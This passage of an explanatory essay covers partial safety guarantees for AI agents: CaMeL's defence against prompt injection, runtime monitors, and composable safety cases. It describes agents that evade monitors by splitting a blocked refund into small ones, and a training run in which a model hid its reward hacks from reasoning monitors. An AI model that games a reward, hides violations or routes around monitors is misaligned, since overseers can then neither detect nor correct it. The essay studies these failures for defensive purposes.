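3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and labels each value with what the system may do with it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against the operator's policies.

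An attacker might write "forward every file to this address" in the document. This may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything or pass instructions to the privileged model. It can only return the wrong address. If the policy forbids sending confidential files to addresses from untrusted documents, the interpreter blocks the email.

As long as the interpreter, the labels and the policies are correct, no tool call breaks a policy, whatever either model writes. This is the assume-guarantee rule with no assumption about the models, so it works for models of any size. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as treating the model as a black box, and contrasts it with a sandbox, which restricts what a program may do on a computer. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still cause private data to be sent out in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL also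 checks where the data came from.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, while completing tasks about as well as before. But CaMeL's policies apply to tools, so they don't cover a model that writes a weapon recipe in its reply to a user who asks for one, or a quarantined model that returns a false summary the user believes. CaMeL therefore guarantees little about refusal or honesty, although it can greatly limit the damage when either fails.

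### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It finds that runtime monitoring, which checks actions as an agent takes them, is the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But the guarantees from monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences, and the review found no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task.

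Another study in the review tested agents that carry out transactions for customers. A monitor blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. For example, an agent that can't issue a large refund without approval might issue several small ones. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the monitor will miss an unsafe action. If an agent tries ten unsafe actions during a task and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of blocking each, it has only about a 54% chance of blocking all ten.

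Dantas and colleagues compared methods against five aims:

- soundness, which means never approving an unsafe plan
- completeness, which means never rejecting a safe one
- scalability to realistic tasks
- semantic grounding, which means that the formal rule matches what people meant
- preserving the agent's usefulness

No method met all five criteria. Specification has been described as the main bottleneck. When language models translated ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. When a translation is wrong, a verifier could correctly prove that a plan obeys a rule nobody intended.

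The evidence behind these figures is limited. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest standard rating for certainty, because each rested on one or two studies in narrow areas. The result on transactions comes from a single study, and stronger agents or better monitors might produce very different results.

### Assembling the evidence automatically

A safety case also has to stay current, because developers often change models, filters and instructions, and old test results may no longer apply. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes attaching machine-readable safety assertions to each part of an AI system, such as a robustness score or a claim that a model contains no deceptive circuits. Formal rules then determine which assertions still hold when developers combine the parts, and the resulting "living safety case" updates as the system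 changes. Zhao's prototype, tested on a system that looks up documents before answering, automatically blocks releases that violate a chosen policy.

A standard format for safety claims about components, with rules for combining them, could prevent the common mistake of replacing a component and still relying on tests of the old one. But the rules can only combine the claims that people supply. Nobody can currently establish that a large model has no deceptive circuits, and recording that claim in a standard format doesn't make it more reliable. A release system might also treat a proof, a test score and an optimistic guess alike once each is a valid entry. The format would need to record how strong the evidence is and what it assumes, along with the claim.

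### When the warning signs disappear

The greatest danger of a partial guarantee is false confidence. A safeguard can appear to work better while the behaviour it is meant to catch gets worse, as happened in a training run at Google.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. These shortcuts, often called reward hacks, earn a high score without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

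*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report about a small run. The run didn't contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

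Suppose the run began with 1,000 shortcuts, and that their number rose in line with those suspicious solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The model took more shortcuts, and the number it hid roughly quadrupled. Yet counting only the shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning would show an improvement of about 10%, and counting words related to hacking would show a much larger one.

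At the start of this run, a developer could have correctly written in a safety case that reading the model's reasoning misses 11.2% of shortcuts. That figure could become wrong even if the method of reading stayed the same, because it depends partly on the model. Claims about probes and filters have the same weakness. Developers therefore need to measure miss rates again after any further training, and avoid training against a signal they also want to use as evidence. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

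Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that the problem is more general. For example, breaking a safety rule might earn a model 10 extra points in training, while a monitor that catches 1 violation in 10 deducts 50 points for each one it catches. On average, a violation then gains 10 points and loses 5, so training favours breaking the rule, and favours undetected violations even more strongly. Better monitors help, but Baum thinks they lead to a cat-and-mouse game in which more training can make a model less safe. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, and how much it matters in practice depends on how often a monitor catches violations and how large the penalty is. The Google run shows that something similar can happen by accident.

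### What remains to be trusted

People who favour partial guarantees argue that each proof leaves fewer things to take on trust, not that the proved parts make everything else safe. Without CaMeL, an operator who lets an agent handle email has to trust one or two language models to resist every hidden instruction. CaMeL lets the operator rely instead on an interpreter and a set of policies, which people can read and test by ordinary means.

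Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an AI component with simpler guards and, where a guard needs AI, surrounding that with a simpler guard too, until the outermost guards are conventional software. This design can give strong assurance for the whole system while assuming little about the AI. They contrast it with trying to make the AI component itself trustworthy, but accept that the two approaches lie on a spectrum and that most systems will need some of each.

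The opposing view is that safety is a property of the whole system in use. Bloomfield and Rushby provide much of the case for this view too. They point out that many of the worst failures in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between components that each meet their requirements. Their examples include the Chernobyl accident and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which flight-control software responded as designed to a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. Engineers often miss such failures because they define the system too narrowly, leaving out the people and organizations around it. On this view, certifying a component can do harm because it draws attention to the part that someone was able to check.

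In practice, the two positions conflict less over tool use than over text. A conventional program can check who will receive an email, so a guard reduces what the operator has to trust. A guard that checks whether a chemistry answer is hazardous has to interpret both chemistry and ordinary language, so it is usually another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard needs some AI to interpret the camera images before it can determine whether the road is clear. Adding such a guard may still lower the risk, but the operator moves much of their trust from one network to another.

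Outsiders can challenge an assumption only if they know about it, so it helps if developers publish what they are still assuming. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), for example, has a separate section for the key assumptions behind its assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. Outsiders can also ask whether the developer has drawn the boundary of the system in the right place. A company could certify every filter and monitor in its own service and still miss a user who gets half of a dangerous procedure from its model and the other half from a competitor's.
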